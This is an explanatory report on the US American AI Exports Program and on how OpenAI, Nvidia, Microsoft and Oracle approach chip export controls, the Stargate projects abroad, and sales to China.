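# How OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle Positioned Themselves for the American AI Exports Program

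## The export program and the chip rules around it

Through the American AI Exports Program, the US Department of Commerce promotes American artificial intelligence to foreign buyers. Companies form a consortium and propose a package of chips, cloud services, models and applications. If Commerce selects, or "designates", the package, American officials recommend it to foreign governments and companies. President Donald Trump ordered the program's creation in July 2025, and Commerce named the first designated packages in November 2026.

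Four American companies have a large stake in the program. OpenAI develops ChatGPT and the models behind it. Nvidia designs most of the world's advanced AI chips. Microsoft and Oracle sell software and cloud computing, which means renting out computing power from their own data centers. All four were selling abroad before the program existed, and their arguments about it are hard to follow without understanding export controls, which are older and have more legal force. Since 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers those controls, has required an export licence (government permission to ship) for advanced AI chips sent to China. Most disputes since then have been about which other countries the requirement should cover.

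### The layers and who sells them

The Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page divides AI technology into five layers, and an offer that covers all five is a "full-stack" package. The four firms fit into the layers roughly like this:

| Layer | What it contains | Who sells it, among the four |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, networking, data centers, cloud services | Nvidia (chips, networking); Microsoft and Oracle (cloud) |
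| 2. Data | Tools to collect, clean, label and manage data | Microsoft and Oracle |
| 3. Models | Large general models and specialized ones | OpenAI; also Microsoft, and Nvidia with open models |
| 4. Security | Protection for models, data and infrastructure | Mainly Microsoft; also Oracle |
| 5. Applications | Finished products for a particular use | OpenAI (ChatGPT), Microsoft (Copilot), Oracle (business software) |

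The table does not show that the firms are one another's customers. Nvidia sells chips to Microsoft and Oracle, which rent computing power to OpenAI. OpenAI then sells a service to the public, so it has a strong interest in chip licences although it does not sell chips. Microsoft comes closest to having a full stack of its own, but it still buys much of its hardware from Nvidia.

### From caps to promotion

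In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier included the United States and 18 allies, among them Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, which could get chips more or less freely. The bottom tier included China, Russia and the other countries under American arms embargoes, which could get almost none. All other countries were in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Each of them had a cap for 2025 to 2027 equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then a standard chip for training AI. A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington, and orders below about 1,700 chips did not count toward the cap.

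Large cloud companies that met the security conditions could get a general approval to build in middle-tier countries without being bound by the national caps. Under that approval, a company could place no more than 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country and no more than a quarter outside the top tier. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. These quotas mattered more to Microsoft and Oracle than the national caps, which limited Nvidia's sales. A further provision affected OpenAI by requiring a licence to export the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most advanced closed models. All four companies objected to some or all of the rule.

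The rule never took effect in practice. Companies were to begin complying on May 15, 2025, but two days earlier Commerce announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. Some exports stayed restricted even after the withdrawal, because a 2023 rule had already required licences for much of the Middle East and Central Asia, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

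Trump's Executive Order 14320, signed on July 23, 2025, shifted policy from rationing exports toward promoting them. According to Commerce's request for public comments in the Federal Register that October, the order aims to extend American leadership in AI and reduce other countries' dependence on technology "developed by our adversaries", which in practice mostly means China. Trump told Commerce to invite proposals from industry consortia. Each proposal had to contain a full-stack package, name its target countries or regions, explain who would build, own and operate the data centers, list the federal help it wanted, and comply with export controls. The order thus created a way to promote chips abroad but left the licensing system in place.

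### How the program took shape

Commerce was slow to turn the order into a working program. In its October request, it asked industry 28 questions, including how to define the layers and whether foreign companies should take part, and received 238 comments. On March 16, 2026, the Department of Commerce (2026) announced a call for proposals from two kinds of consortium. A pre-set consortium is a standing team that offers the full stack to any suitable buyer, while an on-demand consortium forms around one identified deal and supplies only the layers it needs.

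The International Trade Administration, Commerce's export-promotion arm, set out the detailed terms in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). The call opened on April 1 and closed on June 30, but it covered only standing teams and left the on-demand kind to a later notice. Six days after it closed, the agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) put the number of applications at 78. Commerce designated a first 33 packages on November 16, although under the call's timetable, decisions on even the last applications should have come around late September. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reported that Commerce had set November 30 as the opening date for on-demand applications. A company with one foreign deal in hand and no full stack to offer therefore had to wait eight months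 longer than a standing team to apply, which is awkward for a business that grows one country at a time.

By then the program was called the American SI Exports Program, because Trump had told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "AI." He did so in Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

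The eligibility rules are looser than "full-stack American AI" suggests. A consortium needs no particular legal form and can have a single member, and a company may belong to several consortia at once. Each consortium must have one "anchor member", which submits the proposal and deals with Commerce. The anchor must be an American company with its main place of business in the United States and no foreign parent. All four firms are American companies with businesses abroad, so any of them could plausibly be the anchor member.

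The company that supplies the largest share of each layer by value has to be a member of the consortium. If a consortium sells racks of Nvidia chips outright, Nvidia is probably the largest supplier in the hardware layer and has to join. If the consortium rents out cloud computing instead, the largest supplier is probably the cloud operator, and Nvidia can supply the chips without joining.

Commerce also presumes that a package meets its American-content standard if at least 51 percent of the hardware's value comes from manufacturing in the United States, though it can still designate a package that falls below that threshold or reject one that meets it. Nvidia designs its chips in California but has relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them, so packages built on Nvidia hardware could have difficulty reaching 51 percent. A model's owner must be at least 51 percent American-owned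 and controlled, but open-weight models, which anyone can download, have an easier route if a qualifying American company deploys and supports them.

Foreign companies can join. In exceptional cases, one can be the main hardware supplier or provide the model as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in a package for its own country. Companies based in or controlled from a "country of concern", chiefly China, cannot be members or subcontractors. The Secretary of Commerce makes the final decision based on a judgment of "national interest", in consultation with other departments and the White House science office. There is no scoring formula and no limit on the number of winners. CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime* pointed out that this leaves officials a lot of latitude, which seems right.

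### What designation is worth on paper

Commerce puts each designated package on what it calls a menu, which American officials show to foreign buyers. The International Trade Administration also offers "one or more" of several benefits when officials judge them to be in the American interest. Officials may introduce the consortium to foreign governments, lobby for it on particular deals, or feature it at official events. Its licence applications may get priority review. Commerce may also refer it to the federal agencies that finance exports and foreign investment, such as the Export-Import Bank, which can lend or guarantee loans, and the International Development Finance Corporation, which can invest or insure against political risk.

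Designation does not guarantee a licence, a loan, any particular form of lobbying or a customer. The financing agencies keep their own legal limits and lending standards, so a referral gives an applicant priority but does not ensure approval. Commerce also keeps the right to help companies outside the program, sometimes against a designated rival. A firm as large as Microsoft or Nvidia can probably get a meeting with a foreign minister without the program, so it is unclear how much the introductions add.

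Priority licence review looks like the most concrete of the benefits, but it helps only where the law requires a licence. It does little for a data center in Britain or Japan. It could help a lot in the Gulf states, where a delayed licence can leave a finished building without chips. The list of places where it matters grew on the day Commerce named its first packages.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

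On that same Monday, November 16, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security released a 132-page rule on overseas data centers. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual statement for an agency to include. The rule took effect when it was published three days later, with comments to follow.

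The rule closes a gap that officials had deliberately left open. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the bureau took the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company barred from buying Nvidia's best chips could therefore legally rent them in a country such as Malaysia. Under the new rule, anyone who ships advanced chips to an overseas data center needs a licence if they know that it will supply a "significant" volume of computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies with their headquarters, or their parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, of which China is the most important commercially.

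Wiley gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. That is about 760 H100s, or fewer than half as many chips from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. Companies train leading models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the rule also covers much smaller projects.

The licence requirement depends on where the customer has its headquarters, whichever foreign country the data center is in. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives data centers that already serve such customers at this scale 90 days to get a licence. A data center that takes them on later needs a licence at that point. The bureau will decide applications case by case. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks what a shopper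 or a social media user sees next.

A separate provision now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the end customer is, because the bureau sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made elsewhere, and it formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

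The effects on the four firms must be inferred from what each one sells, and they differ considerably. Nvidia has the most to lose from the limit on serving Chinese companies, because overseas data centers that rent to those companies buy its chips, and it must now check whom its customers serve. Under the five-country requirement, Nvidia's sales to local buyers in Southeast Asia and Brazil also need a licence. Some of that demand may return through American cloud companies, which still buy from Nvidia. Nvidia also gains the most from the repeal, which permanently removes a cap on its sales to most of the world.

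In the five countries, Microsoft and Oracle can bring in chips without the licence that a Malaysian or Singaporean competitor needs, an advantage when customers want capacity quickly. This exemption applies only to the five-country provision, so either company still needs a licence to rent a large amount of computing power in an overseas data center to a Chinese company. Oracle is more obviously exposed to that requirement because it has long hosted TikTok, the video app created by the Chinese company ByteDance. The exemption for recommender systems would cover TikTok's feed if Oracle ran it abroad, but not the training of a large language model.

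OpenAI does not offer its services in China, so the limit on Chinese customers does it little direct harm and may help it by making computing power harder for competing Chinese developers to find. Under the five-country provision, the American exemption should apply when OpenAI uses a data center that Microsoft or Oracle owns. But if a local company owns the building and buys the chips, as can easily happen when a government wants AI capacity under national control, that company would need a licence, and a partnership with OpenAI would not by itself exempt it.

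## OpenAI and Oracle: building AI capacity with foreign governments

OpenAI was offering foreign governments something close to a full-stack package before Trump ordered the program's creation. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries as an overseas extension of Stargate, its name for the large data center projects it runs with Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and others. Oracle operates data centers for Stargate and also sells its own clouds to governments. The two companies work closely together and often want the same customers, but they have taken different positions on export controls and China.

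### What OpenAI offered and what it wanted from Washington

OpenAI (2025) offered each partner country help building data centers on its own soil, a version of ChatGPT adapted to its language and public services, and continuing work on security. OpenAI and local investors would also put money into a national start-up fund. In return, the country would invest in the wider Stargate project, which at that point meant data centers in the United States. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), partner countries would also help pay for the infrastructure at home. A host government could therefore help pay for two sets of data centers, one of them abroad. OpenAI did not give a price. It aimed for ten projects with countries or regions in the first phase, all "in coordination with the US government".

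OpenAI described the aim as spreading "democratic AI". Its examples of what the phrase covers do not require a partner country to hold elections: people should be free to choose how they use and direct AI, governments should not use it to amass control, and companies should compete in a free market.

Two months earlier, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, had proposed keeping the Diffusion Rule's three tiers but changing which countries belonged in each. The proposal was part of a submission to the White House on its planned AI Action Plan. The top tier would include countries that committed to democratic AI principles and posed a fairly low risk of letting chips leak to China. The middle tier would keep only countries with a record of failing to stop such leaks, and they would have a clear way to move up. China and a small group of aligned countries would remain in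 the bottom tier, with no access to "democratic AI systems" and possibly tighter chip controls. The proposal would also remove the national caps on computing power.

Lehane also wanted American diplomats to promote exports. They would coordinate foreign bans on chips from China's Huawei and bring allies into a "Compact for AI", whose members would get easier access to capital and supply chains in exchange for shared security standards. He argued that hundreds of billions of dollars were waiting to be invested in AI infrastructure and would go to Chinese-backed projects if the United States moved slowly. The tax credits, loans and purchase guarantees in the submission were for data centers in the United States. For projects abroad, OpenAI mainly wanted permission and diplomatic backing, and in its May offer it sought much of the money from foreign governments.

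Trump's July order adopted the promotional half of this agenda but not the compact, which Lehane had imagined as an agreement among governments. The program instead backs packages that companies assemble.

### Stargate UAE

The United Arab Emirates became the first partner on May 22, 2025. The plan was to build a one-gigawatt cluster of AI computers, which would use about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. The cluster would stand on a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that the American and Emirati presidents had unveiled a week earlier.

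According to SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, and the American company Cisco provides networking and security. SoftBank is a partner with no stated task. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* reported that G42 also pays for the buildings. In *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026), the research group Epoch AI thinks it likely that G42 owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Most of the property is therefore probably Emirati, although the technology is American. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), officials described G42 as the leader of a consortium with American partners. Under the program's later rules, G42 could join a consortium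 but could not be its anchor member, because it is a foreign company.

The UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centers. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the deal as "dual investments", one in each country. AI Spectrum India's *G42 receives U.S. approval for advanced AI chip exports* reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, later promised to match in the United States whatever the company built in the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) says the UAE reaffirmed its commitment to "matching investments". Neither OpenAI nor the bureau gave an amount or a date, so it is hard to check whether the UAE is keeping its commitment.

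Approval for the chips took longer than the announcement suggested. Months after the launch, Maccioni reported for Reuters that the campus deal was still not final because of American security concerns about the UAE's ties to China. G42 later received an approval for advanced chips. In July 2026, Commerce issued a much broader rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It lets Emirati government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft, receive advanced chips without a licence. Other companies in the UAE still need a licence unless Commerce adds them to the list.

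The UAE is the only country in its new export-control group that does not belong to the international export-control regimes, as Freifeld (2026) noted in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. The program now has less to offer OpenAI and Oracle there, since priority licence review is of little use to companies that no longer need a licence to receive chips for their own use.

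Construction has moved slightly more slowly than the partners hoped. In December 2025, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, promised the first 200 megawatts for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported on December 8, 2026, after that quarter had ended, that the two buildings for those 200 megawatts were complete. Finished buildings may still lack working chips, however. Three weeks earlier, Epoch AI had listed the site's running capacity as zero, but noted that its latest satellite image was a year old. If the buildings come into use by the end of December, OpenAI will have met its original target of 2026.

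Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts will power the equivalent of about 253,000 H100 chips, and the full gigawatt about two million. A project this large could hardly have gone ahead under the Diffusion Rule's ordinary national cap of about 50,000.

Plans for the rest of the campus are less certain. In 2026, Iran attacked Gulf states in retaliation for American and Israeli airstrikes. The attacks damaged Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, and Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the Emirati authorities now expect to spread the remaining capacity across the country and put some of it underground. The first phase would continue with added protection. G42 told Reuters that work was going as planned, and OpenAI spoke of "good progress". Epoch AI expects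 the full gigawatt in January 2028, but it bases that estimate on how fast the builders can work and does not mention the war.

### The other national projects

By April 2026, OpenAI had announced Stargate projects in the UAE, Norway, the United Kingdom and Argentina, but had pulled out of the UK project and the Norwegian data center deal, according to w.media's *After UK exit, Stargate pulls out of Norway data center deal* (2026).

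| Project | Plan | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 1 gigawatt, with 200 megawatts in 2026 | First two buildings complete, December 2026 |
| Norway | 230 megawatts, perhaps 520 later | Transferred to Microsoft, April 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Data center capacity from the British company Nscale | Paused, spring 2026 |
| Argentina | National Stargate project | Announced |

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* describes a site at Narvik, in the Arctic, that Nscale would build and own jointly with the Norwegian investor Aker. The site was to hold 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. OpenAI said only that it welcomed "the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", or early customer, and it never signed a contract with Nscale. In April 2026, Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips there, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment, according to Bloomberg's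 *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). The new rental starts in 2027, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*.

OpenAI still plans to use capacity in Narvik, but it would now rent it through Microsoft because that is cheaper, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*. Norway still gets its data center, but OpenAI has no direct commitment to the site.

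OpenAI paused its project in Britain and blamed high energy costs and regulatory uncertainty, The Energy Mag reported in *Microsoft Secures Former OpenAI "Stargate" Site in Norway for AI Infrastructure*. Google was reportedly taking Nscale's London data center. Money may have mattered as much as regulation, since OpenAI's infrastructure plans had shrunk from $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*.

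Who took the financial risk probably explains the difference between Abu Dhabi and Narvik. In the UAE, a state-linked company paid for the buildings whether or not OpenAI cut its budget, while the developers in Norway were relying on a customer that had not signed. For a government considering its own Stargate project, the announcement is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI will come, and a signed commitment to rent the capacity is much stronger evidence.

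Some of OpenAI's agreements with governments involve no data center. In 2025, it agreed to bring an education version of ChatGPT into secondary schools in Estonia and Greece. The UAE deal combines a data center with a promise to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". Some outlets took this to mean a free premium version for everyone, but OpenAI's announcement mentions only the ability to gain access. In autumn 2026, OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and government services, as Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. Deals for services alone are faster and cheaper than construction, and they need no chip licence when the service runs from existing data centers, but the country gets a subscription rather than computing capacity of its own.

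### Oracle's case

Oracle opposed the Diffusion Rule more bluntly than OpenAI did. In January 2025, days before the Biden administration published the rule, Oracle executive Ken Glueck wrote on the company's blog that it would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 percent and hand it to Chinese competitors. Lehane wanted to redraw the tiers, whereas Glueck objected to regulating commercial cloud computing worldwide at all. The 80 percent figure cannot be checked because the rule never took effect. Glueck's prediction also depended on Chinese companies being able to supply whatever American ones were forbidden to sell, which was doubtful for the most advanced chips.

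Oracle offers governments a sovereign cloud, which keeps a country's data, and to some degree the running of the system, under that country's control. Oracle will install a complete cloud inside a customer's own building or let a local company run one under its own brand. Its chairman, Larry Ellison, made the same pitch for Stargate UAE, calling it "a new standard for digital sovereignty". He said in SoftBank Group's release that the project would let every Emirati government agency connect its data to the most advanced models.

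Japan could be the strictest test of that offer. *Oracle leads race to build Japan an air-gapped cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026), drawing on a Financial Times report, put Oracle ahead of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in July 2026 in the race to build the Japanese government a cloud with no connection to the internet. Washington has pressed Tokyo for years to improve its defences against Chinese hacking, and a secure cloud would let the two governments share more secrets. Tokyo had not decided and could still split the work among several suppliers.

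Oracle's advantage there reportedly comes from security and Ellison's closeness to Trump. Neither depends on the program, which had not yet designated any packages. If Oracle wins the contract, that will be better evidence that American pressure and personal access help companies than that designation does.

### The Tencent deal

In October 2026, *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent* (Patrizio, 2026) relayed another Financial Times report, which is harder to reconcile with Oracle's warning about Chinese competitors. Oracle had reportedly agreed to rent about 100,000 AI accelerators (chips specialized for AI) in data centers across Southeast Asia to Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging app WeChat. Tencent would pay $7 billion over five years, about $2.1 billion of it in advance. Neither company had confirmed the deal, and it was unclear whether the chips were Nvidia's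 or its American rival AMD's.

The arrangement appears to have been legal, because the remote-access rule was still a month away. Tencent's executives have said new computing capacity will go first to training larger models and then to running them. Tencent might also resell what it does not need through its own cloud business. Oracle would then be supplying American computing power to a Chinese cloud company, which could use it to compete for the customers Glueck wanted to protect.

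There is a reasonable defence of the deal on grounds of revenue and market share. Tencent would be paying an American company for capacity that the company controls, and the money would help Oracle build more. If Oracle had refused, Tencent might have rented from someone else or bought more Chinese chips. But this defence does little to ease the worry that better computing power will produce better Chinese models.

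The remote-access rule now puts the deal in doubt, because officials can block a contract that Oracle could previously sign without their approval. On the reported terms, the deal needs a licence. The reported order is more than 130 times the rule's threshold if each accelerator is at least as powerful as an H100, and the exemptions for recommender systems and American-owned companies do not cover renting chips to Tencent for training large models. If the capacity was already in use when the rule took effect, Oracle has until about the middle of February 2027 to get a licence. Otherwise, it needs one before providing the capacity.

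OpenAI's stated position is the opposite. Lehane had asked for a complete bar on Chinese access to "democratic AI systems" and had suggested extending controls to chips used for running models at scale. If the reports are right, Oracle, OpenAI's main cloud partner in Stargate, agreed to sell a Chinese competitor a resource that OpenAI wanted to keep from it. The two companies agree that the United States should export more AI, but they disagree on whether those exports should include the Chinese market.

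### "Democratic AI" and dependent buyers

The UAE is an awkward first partner for a project about democratic AI. It is a federation of hereditary monarchies that permits no political parties. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. OpenAI says democratic AI includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control, yet G42 builds the Abu Dhabi data center and probably owns the chips. Freifeld reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, attacked the relationship on other grounds after the July rule, citing reported concerns about technology reaching China and the stake Tahnoun had bought in a Trump family cryptocurrency company.

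In its paper on security for OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI argues that working closely with the American government "best advances democratic AI" and gives countries a clear alternative to authoritarian systems. The UAE deal offers some support for this, because the Emirati government agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, according to Reuters. That commitment matters if the UAE keeps to it, but it concerns which foreign power supplies the country and does not limit how the Emirati state uses AI at home.

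Lehane's tier system might have set such a limit, since it would have required countries to commit to deploying AI in ways that gave their citizens more freedom. The May offer had no comparable test, and the July 2026 rule for the UAE is based on military partnership, investment and export enforcement, so in practice "democratic" has come to mean something closer to "American-supplied".

Buyers also have reason to worry about depending on American companies and officials. OpenAI says that data centers inside a country help support the sovereignty of its data, and Oracle makes a similar promise. Keeping records in a local building does make a government less exposed to foreign courts and cut cables, and an air-gapped cloud is harder for a supplier to switch off remotely. But the country still needs American chips, software updates and permission to buy more chips. G42 and Core42, for example,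 can receive chips without a licence only until April 6, 2027, unless they have become American companies by then or Commerce agrees to extend their approval.

The UAE has more bargaining power than most buyers, though, because OpenAI needs capital. According to Lee, funds in the region were reportedly discussing investing in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A smaller or poorer country buying the same technology would not have this leverage.

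## Nvidia and Microsoft: why market share matters, and whether China belongs in it

Nvidia and Microsoft both argue that American leadership in AI depends on other countries using American technology. They disagree about China, largely because they sell different things. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks the United States must not lose the Chinese market. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, cares mostly about other markets, and Microsoft backed a bill that would have given Chinese buyers the lowest priority for advanced chips.

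### Huang's argument

Huang's case starts with software developers, who write AI programs for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, the company's programming tools. Moving that code to another company's chips takes extra work. Each developer who uses CUDA adds code that others can reuse, so Nvidia's platform becomes the standard, and chip sales pay for the research that keeps it ahead. If export controls shut Nvidia out of China, he argues, developers there will write for Huawei's chips instead. Huawei would get the sales, the research money, and eventually a platform it could sell abroad.

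Huang has made this case consistently for at least a year and a half. In May 2025, he told investors that whichever platform won over AI developers would win in AI, and at a trade show in Taipei that month he called the export controls "a failure". In April 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In December, he was still defending licensed sales and warned that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, says the United States should not sell China powerful chips at all.

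The claim that winning developers makes a platform the standard is the best supported part of the argument. AMD and Intel have made capable AI chips for years but haven't reduced Nvidia's dominance, in large part because their software is weaker.

The argument that Nvidia needs Chinese sales to fund its research looks much weaker. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data center chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2 percent of its total revenue of $115.8 billion that quarter, a figure given in GeekRadar's *Nvidia brings Jensen Huang back as CEO while its board investigation continues* (2026). An open Chinese market would be worth far more, and in 2025 Huang put its potential at around $50 billion a year. But Nvidia can clearly pay for its research without it. Huang's point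 about Huawei is stronger, because Huawei's chip business is much smaller and might depend on the customers that Nvidia loses.

### What Nvidia still sells in China

Nvidia had "about 95% market share" in China before the controls, Huang said in an interview quoted in the Associated Press report *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). In May 2025, he put its share at 50 percent. For all of 2025, Nvidia had 55 percent and Huawei about 20 percent, according to 凤凰网's *出口管制埋下伏笔！黄仁勋离职前英伟达已遭遇国产芯片冲击* (2026), a user-submitted article on a Chinese news site and a weaker source than the others. The research firm IDC put Nvidia at 34 percent and Huawei at 28 percent for the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's shipments fell 44 percent from a year earlier, to 678,000 AI accelerators, according to China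 Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026).

Huang has also called Nvidia's share in China zero, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Duprey (2026) pointed out that claim in *Jensen Huang Said Its China AI Business Was Dead*, after Reuters found $3.2 billion of Nvidia business in Chinese procurement records. Huang may have meant new sales of the most advanced chips, while IDC counts accelerators of every grade, but "zero" overstates the loss either way.

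The direction is clear enough, and it fits Huang's prediction that controls would help Huawei. But the case of the H200, a powerful chip from Nvidia's previous generation, suggests that American controls are no longer the only obstacle to Nvidia's sales in China, or even the main one. Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 Commerce began reviewing applications case by case. The chips had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25 percent tariff. Washington eventually approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

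*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries of H200s to China were still negligible in July. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) explained that Beijing let the first chips in during August but required each company to keep most of its allowance outside mainland China. The allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips per company. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission, AsiaOne reported. That stockpile nearly equals Nvidia's total shipments to China in the first half of the year, by IDC's count.

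On November 17, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China and did not expect any such sales in the next quarter, but she gave no reason.

Huang could reply that the controls caused Beijing to turn away from American chips, and the Associated Press report gives him some support. By the time Trump allowed the sales, China had switched to promoting its own chips. Even if he is right, that switch weakens the case for loosening controls now. If Beijing wants its companies to stop using American chips, more American licences will not bring back the old market share.

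Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23. By then, Nvidia had also formed a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls. On the day he returned, Washington put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and Nvidia customer, on its trade blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026).

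Ten days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had followed the rules. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) describes senators from both parties challenging his judgment. The smuggling helps his economic argument in one respect, because it suggests that Chinese developers still want Nvidia's chips badly enough to break the law for them. But it hurts him politically, because Nvidia has to persuade Congress that it knows where its chips go if it wants permission to sell more to China.

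### Smith's argument

Smith set out Microsoft's position in *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025), an essay published that January, before Trump took office. He argued that protecting chips through export controls matters, but that the race to spread American technology to other countries matters more. He said the "fastest first mover" would probably win that race, because countries tend to stay with the supplier whose platform they build on.

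He repeated the argument at a Senate hearing in May 2025, saying that the "number one factor" in the race with China is "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness*.

In his written testimony, *Winning the AI Race*, Smith (2025) tied adoption to skills, investment and trust. In his account, Britain led the first industrial revolution and the United States the second because their workers learned to use the new machines quickly and widely. His skills proposals are mostly about training Americans, so they have little direct bearing on exports. Investment and trust concern foreign buyers more directly. These buyers need investment in data centers and services that suit them, and they need to trust that American suppliers will protect their data and that Washington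 will not cut them off.

That is why Smith objected to the Diffusion Rule's caps on chips. He supported its security standards for data centers, but said that customers in countries such as Poland, India and the UAE had begun to fear losing access and might turn to China. He thought American companies could outspend China on their own if the government let them build quickly. Microsoft had announced plans to invest more than $35 billion in 14 countries within three years. He did not ask Washington to match Chinese subsidies, except perhaps in some developing countries.

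Smith's main historical example is Huawei's rise in telephone networks. He recalled that American and European companies such as Lucent and Ericsson set the early standards, but Huawei overtook them with heavy investment and Chinese government subsidies, especially in poorer countries. The example shows that price and financing matter, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim about first movers, because the Western companies moved first and lost.

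Microsoft's own figures on Chinese models raise a similar difficulty. In January 2026, the company estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot whose models anyone can download, two to four times as much as people in other regions. Outside China, DeepSeek's share was highest in countries such as Belarus, Cuba and Russia, where American services are restricted or absent. These estimates support Smith's warning that Chinese technology will fill any gap American companies leave. But they also suggest that people in many places will accept a free product that works, whether or not they trust its maker.

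### Microsoft in the UAE and Kenya

The UAE is the best example of Smith's approach. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, according to The National's *Microsoft president wants to see US replicate Abu Dhabi's AI efforts* (2025). In November 2025, Smith put Microsoft's total commitment in the country at $15.2 billion from 2023 to 2029, with just over $7.3 billion spent by the end of 2025. The total includes the G42 stake, data centers and local running costs.

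Microsoft also obtained chip licences before most of its competitors. By Smith's account, licences from the Biden administration let it bring the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips into the UAE, and in September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, so the licences together covered the equivalent of roughly 26,000 H100s. That is about a tenth of the planned first phase of Stargate UAE and would have been well under the Diffusion Rule's national cap. Microsoft got much of what it wanted in the UAE under the old licensing system, so its objection to caps was mostly about future growth.

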